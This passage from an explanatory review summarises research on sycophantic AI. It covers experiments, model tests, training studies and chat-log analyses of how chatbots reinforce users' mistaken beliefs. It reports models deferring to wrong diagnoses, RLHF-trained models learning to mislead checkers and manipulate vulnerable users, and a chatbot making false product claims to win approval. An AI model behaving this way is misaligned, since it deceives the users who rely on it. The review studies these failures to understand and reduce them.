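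| 50% dark cells, after the advice stopped | 76% chose the answer the AI had favoured | 39% chose that answer |
| All other images, after the advice stopped | 0% errors | 2% errors |

After the advice stopped, the students' error rate was still about three-quarters of what it had been, and they made the same mistake on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had not seen before. On the images where the AI had been right, the students who had used it did slightly better than the other students, so they had kept good habits as well as bad ones.

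The low error rate in the control group shows that the evidence was easy to read. But the students got no feedback on their answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether feedback would have corrected them. Those who made the most errors rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate, which suggests they hadn't noticed where it misled them. Vicente and colleagues caution that the task was much simpler than a real diagnosis. They tested for lasting effects only within the same session, so the bias might still fade within a day or a week.

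### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

A chatbot can also supply evidence relevant to the user's belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* examines the case where this evidence is an example chosen to fit the hypothesis the user has just stated. Like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model, this user calculates correctly but mistakes the example for a fair sample.

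Let *p*(*h*) be her belief in a hypothesis before she sees an example *d*, and *p*(*h* | *d*) her belief afterwards. She states hypotheses in proportion to how much she believes them, and the chatbot picks examples typical of the hypothesis she states. Each example therefore turns up exactly as often as she would expect from her current beliefs, with probability *p*(*d*). Her average belief after one example is

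Σ *p*(*h* | *d*) × *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. On average, then, her belief does not move.

Suppose 100 users are each 70% sure of a false hypothesis and 30% sure of the true one, and an example favours the correct hypothesis 60% of the time. Seventy users state the false hypothesis and 30 the true one. If the chatbot picks examples as though each user were right, 54 users get one that favours the false hypothesis, and their confidence in it rises to 78%. For the other 46, it falls to 61%. Average confidence in the false hypothesis stays at 70%. A fair source would give only 40 users a misleading example, and the average would fall to just under 68%.

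A user who keeps asking about the same hypothesis becomes more certain of it whether it is true or false, and the average does not show this effect on individuals.

The accompanying experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people think of something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". Over three rounds, participants stated a rule, rated how likely it was to be right, and then received another sequence from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Different groups got different kinds of sequences. In the three groups where the researchers controlled the examples, every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule.

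| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the participant's guess. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to make participants feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

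The evidence is stronger for an effect on confidence than for an effect on finding the rule. Sequences chosen to contradict the guess lowered confidence much more than sequences chosen to confirm it, but the difference in how many people found the rule was not statistically significant. About 16% of participants in the random group dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the averages may not describe everyone who started.

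Even with random sequences, seven in ten participants failed to find the rule. A sequence such as 2-8-14 proves that "each number is two more than the last" is wrong, but it doesn't identify the right rule. Someone who learns this way may give up a false belief without replacing it with a true one, which is still an improvement if she was about to act on the false one.

### When people see the correct answer

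Results can improve people's judgement when they are accurate and easy to compare with the advice. Glickman and Sharot tested this with a second task, in which 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots in a cloud that were moving to the right. Participants worked with three algorithms in turn and saw each algorithm's answer only after giving their own. One algorithm was always right, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors.

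With the accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They did better than with the algorithm that made random errors, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In follow-up studies where people used just one algorithm for five blocks, both effects were larger and grew over time.

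Glickman and Sharot present this as evidence that accurate AI improves human judgement. It also shows why giving users the correct answer matters. People learned both from the accurate algorithm, which gave them the true result after every attempt, and from the biased one, which gave them a false result. They believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both influenced them equally, so they had little idea that the biased algorithm was changing their judgement.

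In two experiments reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first made all their predictions alone, then revised them one by one after seeing the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate. After each revision, some participants learned what the couple had actually decided, from a source other than the AI.

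Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction).

If someone changes her estimate from 40% to 60% after seeing the AI predict 80%, she has moved halfway to the AI's prediction, so the weight she gives its advice is 0.5. The weight is 1 if she copies the AI's prediction and 0 if she ignores it.

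In both experiments, seeing the outcomes raised the weight participants gave to the AI's predictions by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which makes sense because the AI was usually more accurate than they were. The participants' own accuracy improved only slightly, and the gain was statistically significant in only one experiment. Explanations of how the AI had reached its predictions had no reliable effect.

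To find out why, Ahn and colleagues looked at how participants responded to individual mistakes. After following AI advice that turned out to be less accurate than their own first prediction, participants gave the AI's advice less weight the next time, but only in the groups that saw the results. Seeing the outcome therefore did weaken their trust, as a corrective loop requires.

However, this correction often made people less accurate. When following the AI had made their prediction less accurate, participants also made larger errors on the next couple, because they were now turning away from an AI that was usually more accurate than they were. Feedback also made their reactions more extreme. They moved beyond the AI's prediction in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without it, and moved away from the prediction in 7% with feedback and 3% without it. These analyses were exploratory (not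 specified in advance), so the explanation needs a separate test.

Learning from outcomes is difficult partly because a single result is weak evidence of how accurate a percentage forecast was. Suppose an AI correctly estimates a 70% chance that a couple will go on a second date, and a user estimates 50%. The user's estimate will still be closer to the result in the three cases out of ten where the couple decides against it. A user who loses trust in the AI each time this happens is reacting to chance. She would need to compare the forecasts over many couples to see that the AI's were better.

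### What separates the tasks

The experiments differ in what participants could learn after giving an answer.

| Task | What participants saw next | What they could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Treating patients with an AI label | Whether the patient recovered | Treated with untreated patients, if they had enough of both |
| Judging faces | The AI's answer | Their answer with the AI's, but not with the truth |
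| Classifying tissue images | Nothing about the result | The image with the rule they had learned |
| Finding the rule for the numbers | Another sequence | Their guess with the sequence, though it might have been chosen to fit |
| Predicting second dates | The couple's decision | The AI's prediction and their own with the truth |

The contrast between patients and couples is especially useful because participants in both tasks saw results immediately. A prediction about a couple doesn't affect what the couple decides, so one result shows whether the AI and the participant were each right. But a physician who gives a patient the drug never learns what would have happened without it.

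An investor who writes down his own forecast for a share price before asking a chatbot is in nearly the same position as the dating participants, provided his trades are too small to move the price. Anna is closer to the physicians in Experiment 2, because her remedy does little or nothing and her illness usually goes away.

None of these experiments tested how people learn when the result comes months later or when a mistake damages their health or savings. High stakes might make people look harder for evidence, but they could also make it more painful to admit an error. Delay would probably make learning harder, because other things could also have affected the result by then.

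People can create some of the missing comparisons by sometimes not acting on the advice. Vinas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people with a limited budget gave a useless medicine to fewer patients, saw more patients recover without it, and overestimated its effect less. But when the 2025 experiment combined a tight budget with a false label, participants withheld an effective drug mainly from patients labelled "barely sensitive". A fair comparison would require choosing the untreated patients at random from both groups.

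This is rarely practical for one person. Anna could take her supplement for every other cough and keep a record. But if the supplement raised her chance of recovering within ten days from 90% to 95%, she would need more than 400 coughs with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

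## Tests of how a user's mistakes change an AI system's answers

In most of the experiments on people, the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance, so participants' beliefs couldn't change them. In tests of AI systems, researchers usually script a user with a mistaken belief instead, and measure how much that belief changes the system's answers. The change can happen within a conversation or later, when developers train a system on users' ratings.

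### Simulated patients with a wrong diagnosis

Many people who ask a chatbot about symptoms already have a diagnosis in mind. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how this affects the accuracy of a model's answers, using 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The language model GPT-4o-mini played either an ordinary patient, who described the whole case evenly, or a biased one. The biased patient believed one of the three wrong answers, stressed the facts that fitted it and played down the rest, but was not supposed to leave anything out. The model under test talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose an answer.

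Zuo and colleagues also tried a "dual-system" design. The first model still talked to the patient, but a second model, o1-mini, read the conversation and chose the answer. OpenAI built o1-mini to reason at length before it answers.

| Model that talked to the patient | It also chose the answer: ordinary patient | It also chose the answer: biased patient | o1-mini chose the answer: ordinary patient | o1-mini chose the answer: biased patient |
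|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

All six models did worse with the biased patient when they chose the answer themselves. The drop in accuracy ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did no better than random guessing among four options.

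The share of wrong answers that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with one third, the share expected if a model picked at random among the three wrong answers. That baseline is probably too low, because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, and a model might have favoured that answer even if the patient had not mentioned it.

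The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is too large for this to explain. Its 25% accuracy and the 81% share imply that it gave the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of consultations. With ordinary patients it was wrong in only 36%, so even if all of those errors had been the same diagnosis, the patient's bias must have added about 25 points. The same calculation is inconclusive for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the main evidence that the patient influenced it is its 7-point loss of accuracy.

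### Why instructions helped less than a second model

Zuo and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction to protect the models from patients' biases. Telling a model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised the accuracy of all six models with biased patients, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling it to look for bias in what the patient said raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 7.8 points but slightly lowered that of two other models. Telling it to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered the accuracy of four of the six.

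A warning about bias may fail because a biased story consists largely of real symptoms. Anna did have a cough, take the supplement and recover. A model that discounted everything she said in support of her theory would discard true information.

The researchers also lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This did not help, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's score dropped another 13.3 points. Zuo and colleagues suggest that a low temperature makes a model follow the most likely continuation of the conversation more closely, and that the patient's story has already changed what that continuation is.

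The dual-system design raised accuracy by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the six models and lowered it by one point for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from o1-mini being a better diagnostician, since it also raised accuracy with ordinary patients by 2.9 to 17 points.

The results suggest that a model that talks to the patient can pass on the patient's mistake to the model that chooses the answer. When o1-mini did both, its accuracy was about 2 points lower with biased patients (85.1%) than with ordinary ones (87.2%). When it read conversations that other models had held, biased patients lowered its accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points. The other models may have agreed with the patient, so that both speakers in the record seemed to support the wrong diagnosis. Another possible reason is that o1-mini asked better questions when it held the conversation itself.

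These tests probably overstate the danger for most users. The simulated patients firmly stated a wrong diagnosis at the start, kept to it throughout and used medical terms that few patients know. Zuo and colleagues describe the design as a stress test. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones lost much less accuracy than the weaker ones.

### Newer models and a specialist's mistaken opinion

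Newer models can still be misled. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested five in March 2026: ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model 200 mouth and jaw cases to diagnose, half of them with an image, and presented every case three times in separate sessions. The first version was neutral. The second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

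The models' average accuracy fell from 58.8% with the neutral version to 35.5% with the specialist's supposed opinion. Gemini 3 fell from 65.0%, the highest of the five, to 32.5%. DeepSeek V3.2 fell the least, by 15.5 points. The odds that a model would give the suggested diagnosis were nearly three times as high when the suggestion was attributed to the specialist as when it was unattributed.

The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of their errors. It fell from 89.6% to 76.7%, much less than accuracy did. With the neutral version, the models were only about 3.5 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With the specialist's opinion, the difference was not significant.

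However, following a specialist isn't always a mistake. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time, a model is right 59% of the time, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the specialist about 86% of the time, so a model that never deferred would do worse overall. Geduk and colleagues made the specialist wrong in every case, so their test measures what happens when the quoted expert is mistaken or doesn't exist. A chatbot can't easily tell such an expert from one who is right, because if Anna types that her doctor recommended the supplement, it has only her statement as evidence.

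How often recent models give in to users depends heavily on the test. Across the five models and the two kinds of hint, Geduk and colleagues found rates from 12.5% to 54.0%. They cite a recent preprint that reported 7.1% for five leading models in 200 clinical scenarios, and SycEval, which reported 58.2% in medical and mathematical tasks. The studies differ in who the simulated user is, how many times the user pushes back and which answers count as sycophantic.

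In Chandra and colleagues' mathematical model of one user and one chatbot, a false belief could sustain itself once the chatbot was sycophantic in more than about 17% of rounds. The published rates fall on both sides of that threshold, although they don't measure quite the same thing as the rate in the model.

Geduk and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning features off. The five models might have done better with those features on, since the reasoning model o1-mini resisted biased patients well when it held the conversation itself. The questions were in Turkish, and each model answered each version only once, so the figures for individual models are less certain than the overall fall in accuracy.

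### When a model reads its own earlier answer

A chatbot's own mistakes can also affect its later answers, because its replies become part of the conversation. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, studied this with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points during the first day, a language model estimated each patient's chance of needing one within 24 hours. It made each estimate after the first twice, once from the patient's data alone and once with its previous assessment added.

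The previous assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, with no change in the rest. Zeng and Zhang found almost the same pattern when the model predicted which patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure. They ran the ventilator test on eight models in total, and for every model the previous assessment worsened more estimates than it improved.

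To isolate the effect of the earlier assessment, the researchers then replaced it with a number they chose and kept the patient's data the same. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

About 30% of a change in the earlier estimate carried over to the next one. If that share stayed constant, an error would die out by itself over the next few estimates. An estimate that was 40 points too high would make the next one about 12 points too high, the third about 4 and the fourth about 1.

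Stored user memory could keep an error from dying out, because the system may read the same note before every new answer. While a note that was 40 points off stayed in memory, each later estimate would be about 12 points off. Zeng and Zhang did not test stored memory, so this assumes that a model would treat such a note like its own previous assessment.

The models also raised their estimates of a patient's risk by 45 points after strong signs that the patient was getting worse, but lowered them by only 26 after equally strong signs of improvement. Part of this gap arose because many estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but some of it remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for that. An estimate that is too high may therefore be harder to correct than one that is too low.

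Telling the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date slightly weakened the assessment's influence but didn't improve the estimates. The share of estimates that the earlier assessment made worse was 4 percentage points higher than with the standard instructions. A stricter rule let the earlier assessment change an estimate only when the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. With this rule, the share that got worse among the estimates whose accuracy changed fell from 60% to 47%, but the earlier assessment was allowed to count in only 6% of cases.

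Qwen3-8B, the main model in these tests, predicted poorly even without the earlier assessment, with an AUC of 0.545 (0.5 is chance). An earlier assessment from such a weak model contains little useful information, but one from a better model might help more often than it harms.

### Investment advice that follows the investor

In medicine, researchers can compare a chatbot's answer with the right diagnosis. To assess investment advice, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, compared it with a fund that tracks shares worldwide. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000 for a hypothetical investor aged 15, 30 or 50 with a low, medium or high risk tolerance. Ten requests for each combination of chatbot, age and risk tolerance produced 270 portfolios.

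The chatbots' portfolios were less diversified than the comparison fund. More than 93% of their shares were American, compared with 59% in the fund. The chatbots put over half of the money into single shares or actively managed funds, which try to beat the market. Depending on the chatbot, up to 28% of the money went into the three shares that investors had traded most in the previous three months, compared with 9% in the fund.

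The investor's stated attitude to risk had a large effect on the share of money in the three most traded companies. This share was as low as 0.7% when the investor wanted few risks and reached 38% when the investor welcomed risk.

Adapting to a client's wishes is part of an adviser's job, so this difference alone doesn't prove sycophancy. But a good adviser would point out that someone who wants more risk can hold more shares in a broad fund instead of betting on a few popular companies. The comparison fund is also a poor standard for cautious investors, because it contains only shares and they would normally want some bonds.

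Over the following 18 months, the risk-adjusted returns of the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did not differ significantly from the fund's, while Copilot's were significantly worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the good results partly to a boom in technology shares, which the chatbots had favoured. An investor who judged the advice by his account balance would have seen nothing wrong with it. If he then told the chatbot that he had done well and wanted to take more risk, the study's results suggest that its next portfolio would be even more concentrated. Winder and colleagues did not test this second round, and nobody invested money on the chatbots' advice.

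A broad instruction reduced these risks more than a narrow one. When the investor asked to avoid management fees, ChatGPT still put 48% of the money into single shares and actively managed funds. When he asked it to avoid "common investment mistakes such as lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management", it no longer significantly favoured the most traded shares and cut the American portion to about 80%. An investor who believes in picking winners is unlikely to add this instruction, since knowing to ask for it requires already understanding most of the problem.

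Most of these results come from 2023 chatbots. In a smaller test, the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended investments with the same kinds of risk, concentrated in even fewer industries. About 95% of the original recommendations ended with a warning to do more research or consult an adviser, but the advice itself was fairly assertive.

### How early ratings reward agreement

When an AI system is trained on ratings, one user's mistake can affect the answers other users get. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. With Anna's question about her supplement, it would work roughly as follows.

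1. The model generates two answers. One says that the supplement works within ten days, and the other says that no good trial supports it.
2. Anna, or a paid rater, marks the answer she prefers.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict such ratings.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.
5. Ten days later Anna's cough is better or it isn't. The rating stays the same either way.

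At the second step, Anna can judge only how the answer looks to her, which depends on what she already believes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the people who ask about the supplement believe in it. Believers approve of the confident answer 90% of the time and the cautious one 40% of the time. Sceptics approve of the confident answer 30% of the time and the cautious one 80% of the time. The confident answer then gets 78% approval overall and the cautious one 48%, so training moves the chatbot towards the confident answer. This can happen even if everyone rates honestly, because people with a particular belief are more likely to ask about it.

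Zuo and colleagues raise the same concern about patients, whose feedback may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. They recommend relying on feedback from medical experts instead, at least for now.

### Whether people prefer agreement

Research on real ratings supports this account. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed human preference data of the kind developers use for training. They found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

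More recent evidence comes from advice about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models approved of what a user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a dispute. The voters had blamed the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

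Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants who got sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by more in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the live conversations.

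The 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, covers two of the three experiments. In both, participants still rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They gave these ratings immediately, before they could find out how the other person would react.

A difference of 9%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, is modest, but training can amplify it, because a model that always picks the answer with the higher predicted rating will pick the agreeable one nearly every time. Glickman and Sharot's network similarly exaggerated a small bias in its training answers. Developers can limit this effect by combining user ratings with other signals, such as checks of factual accuracy.

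Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so their experiments establish the preference but not its effect on training. They also had no independent way of knowing who was right in the real conflicts, so the AI may sometimes have been correct when it told a user she had done nothing wrong.

### What training on ratings has done to models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of training directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval, then had people check the models' answers under time pressure. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

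In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to behave badly towards those users and normally towards everyone else, even when the vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total. A developer who checked average behaviour could miss this, and a low overall rate of sycophancy doesn't guarantee a low rate for the users most likely to act on it.

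The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

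OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because, like the ratings, it measured whether users liked the answers.

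In the same account, OpenAI said that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. This is one of the few statements from a developer about stored memory.

This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, and the update combined several changes. Without a published comparison between versions trained with and without the user ratings, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. But OpenAI did train a widely used chatbot partly on immediate user ratings, and it considered them a likely cause of the sycophancy that followed.

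### Ratings given after the outcome

One possible remedy is to ask for the rating after the outcome is known. But waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people come to harm to collect their ratings would be unethical. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before asking for a rating, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

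Their argument compares two ways to value an answer. Let *U*(*s*) be how good an outcome *s* is for the user, and *b*(*s*) how likely she thinks it is after talking to the chatbot. In simplified form, a rating given at the end of the conversation reflects

Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The chatbot can raise this value by making her expectations, *b*(*s*), more optimistic, even if her real prospects stay the same. Ratings given after simulated outcomes reflect, on average,

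Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*),

where *P*(*s*) comes from a simulator that hasn't seen the chatbot's answer. Exaggeration no longer helps the chatbot, because it can't change *P*(*s*).

Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1, buying nothing as 0 and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely claims that a set has 8K and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. The truthful answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the lie, although the purchase is actually worth −1.

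Liang and colleagues trained small language models either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after simulated outcomes. A larger model gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, but the real value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. This training led the model to generate false claims about which features products had. Training on ratings after simulated outcomes raised both satisfaction and real value. The researchers found similar differences when the chatbots recommended restaurants and courses.

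The researchers then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots with 200 people, who each had a requirement to meet and didn't know the products' features.

| Result with human participants | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
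| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the decision, participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

The test favoured the method in several ways. The models were small, and the participants chose from prepared questions and answers and learned the outcome at once. Most importantly, the outcome was easy to interpret, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation.

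Anna's cough would be a much harder case. Most people with her cough recover whatever they take, so a realistic simulation would usually show her recovering. She would probably still approve of the chatbot's answer, and training would reward the unjustified claim again. The simulator could make things worse if it had learned the same falsehood as the chatbot and showed the supplement curing people who would otherwise have stayed ill.

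Ratings given in hindsight would be more useful if the rater also saw what would have happened without the advice. Anna would need to see recovery rates with and without the supplement, and an investor would need to see how his share's gain compared with the market's. Liang and colleagues did not test ratings with such a comparison. To make one for medical questions, the simulator would need reliable data on untreated patients.

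## Records from systems in use: chat logs, hospital data and surveys

Liang and colleagues had to simulate outcomes because a developer seldom learns what happened to a user after a conversation. Records from systems in use have similar gaps. A chat log stops when the user closes the window. A hospital's files show what happened to a patient, but often not whether a prediction changed the treatment. A survey depends on people noticing that advice was wrong and remembering it. But unlike most experiments, these records show what people did when no researcher had chosen their questions or beliefs.

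### Chat logs from people with delusions

Dohnány and colleagues found mutual influence between two copies of a language model. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for it in real conversations. They collected 390,447 messages from 19 people, some of them members of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them. Ten of the 19 had mainly used GPT-4o and one had mainly used GPT-5. The model is unknown for the other eight.

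A language model labelled messages as delusional if they seemed to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It gave this label to 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages. Many of these were about the chatbot being conscious or about pseudoscientific theories.

The team's statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later messages more likely to be delusional. If a user claims to have discovered a new law of nature, the claim can push the chatbot towards agreeing, and it can also make the user more likely to repeat it. Chatbot messages can likewise influence both speakers. For each of these four paths the model estimates a starting strength, β, and a rate of decay, λ. After *n* turns by the speaker under influence, the remaining push from one message is

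β × e^(−λ*n*).

Each earlier message's push adds to the log-odds that the next message is delusional. Estimating the strength and decay of these pushes separately can distinguish a strong, brief influence from a weak, lasting one. The "left after two turns" column below is calculated from the published decay rates.

| Influence | Starting strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Left after two turns | Average accumulated push |
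|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 5% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 18% | 0.38 |
| User on her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 56% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 58% | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is initially about 4.5 times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it fades faster. After roughly two turns, the chatbot's influence is stronger.

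The chatbot's influence on its own later messages builds up the most. Its average effect of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. Zeng and Zhang found a similar effect in medical predictions, where a model's earlier estimate pulled the next one towards it. The averages for the other three paths of influence are too uncertain to rank.

This result complicates the usual explanation that sycophancy causes such spirals. A chatbot that stopped echoing the user could still continue a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. Starting a new conversation with no stored memory might also help, but the study did not test this.

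Removing the path from chatbot to user made the statistical model fit the logs much worse. The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict what users wrote next, beyond what the users' own earlier messages could predict. This suggests that influence runs in both directions, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages affected users. A sleepless night or the start of a manic episode could make a user more delusional for hours, and the chatbot's replies might only reflect this. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but provoking delusions would be unethical.

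The labels are another possible source of error. The labelling model read the three preceding messages along with each new one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made an ambiguous user message look delusional too. Human raters agreed only moderately on which messages qualified.

All 19 people had experienced fairly severe delusional episodes while using a chatbot. The study had no logs from people who voiced a strange idea and then dropped it, so it can't show how common these spirals are or what stops them. It also did not examine the effect of replies in which the chatbot disagreed. The labels describe messages, so they don't indicate how firmly a user believed what she wrote, or what she did after logging off.

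### A week of conversations with Claude

Estimating how common such conversations are requires a sample of ordinary users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Language models classified the conversations, which protected users' privacy. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The scale most relevant to the feedback loop measures "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. A severe rating means, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%)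 was rated severe on this scale.

For conversations with a moderate or severe rating, the classifier also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened.

- **Adopted false beliefs** appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, about one in 2,100 or 720 in the sample. Some of these users had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted people they suspected of plotting against them.
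- **Actions that didn't fit the user's own values** appeared in 0.018%, about one in 5,600 or 270 in the sample. Typically, a user sent a message that Claude had drafted to a partner or relative and then regretted it.

The first figure may include people who adopted a false belief without acting on it, because a statement such as "you've opened my eyes" could count as a sign of believing it. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of these users acted.

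Some of these conversations show nearly the whole loop. A user asks for advice, follows it, and returns to the same conversation to describe the result, which can then shape Claude's next reply. But most users who had adopted a false belief kept it, so they probably reported a mistaken interpretation of events.

The rate varied widely by subject. The classifier found moderate or severe potential for any of the kinds of harm in the study in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. A user like Anna, who asks about her health, is therefore in a group with a higher risk than the average across all conversations.

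In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common problem was that Claude validated what the user already thought. It rarely made things up. Most users sought this approval and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Chandra and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, although here a language model identified it from summaries of groups of conversations.

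### How far to trust these rates

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because they analysed each conversation separately. The figures miss people who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again, as well as those who reported the result in a new conversation. The first screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations in a validation test.

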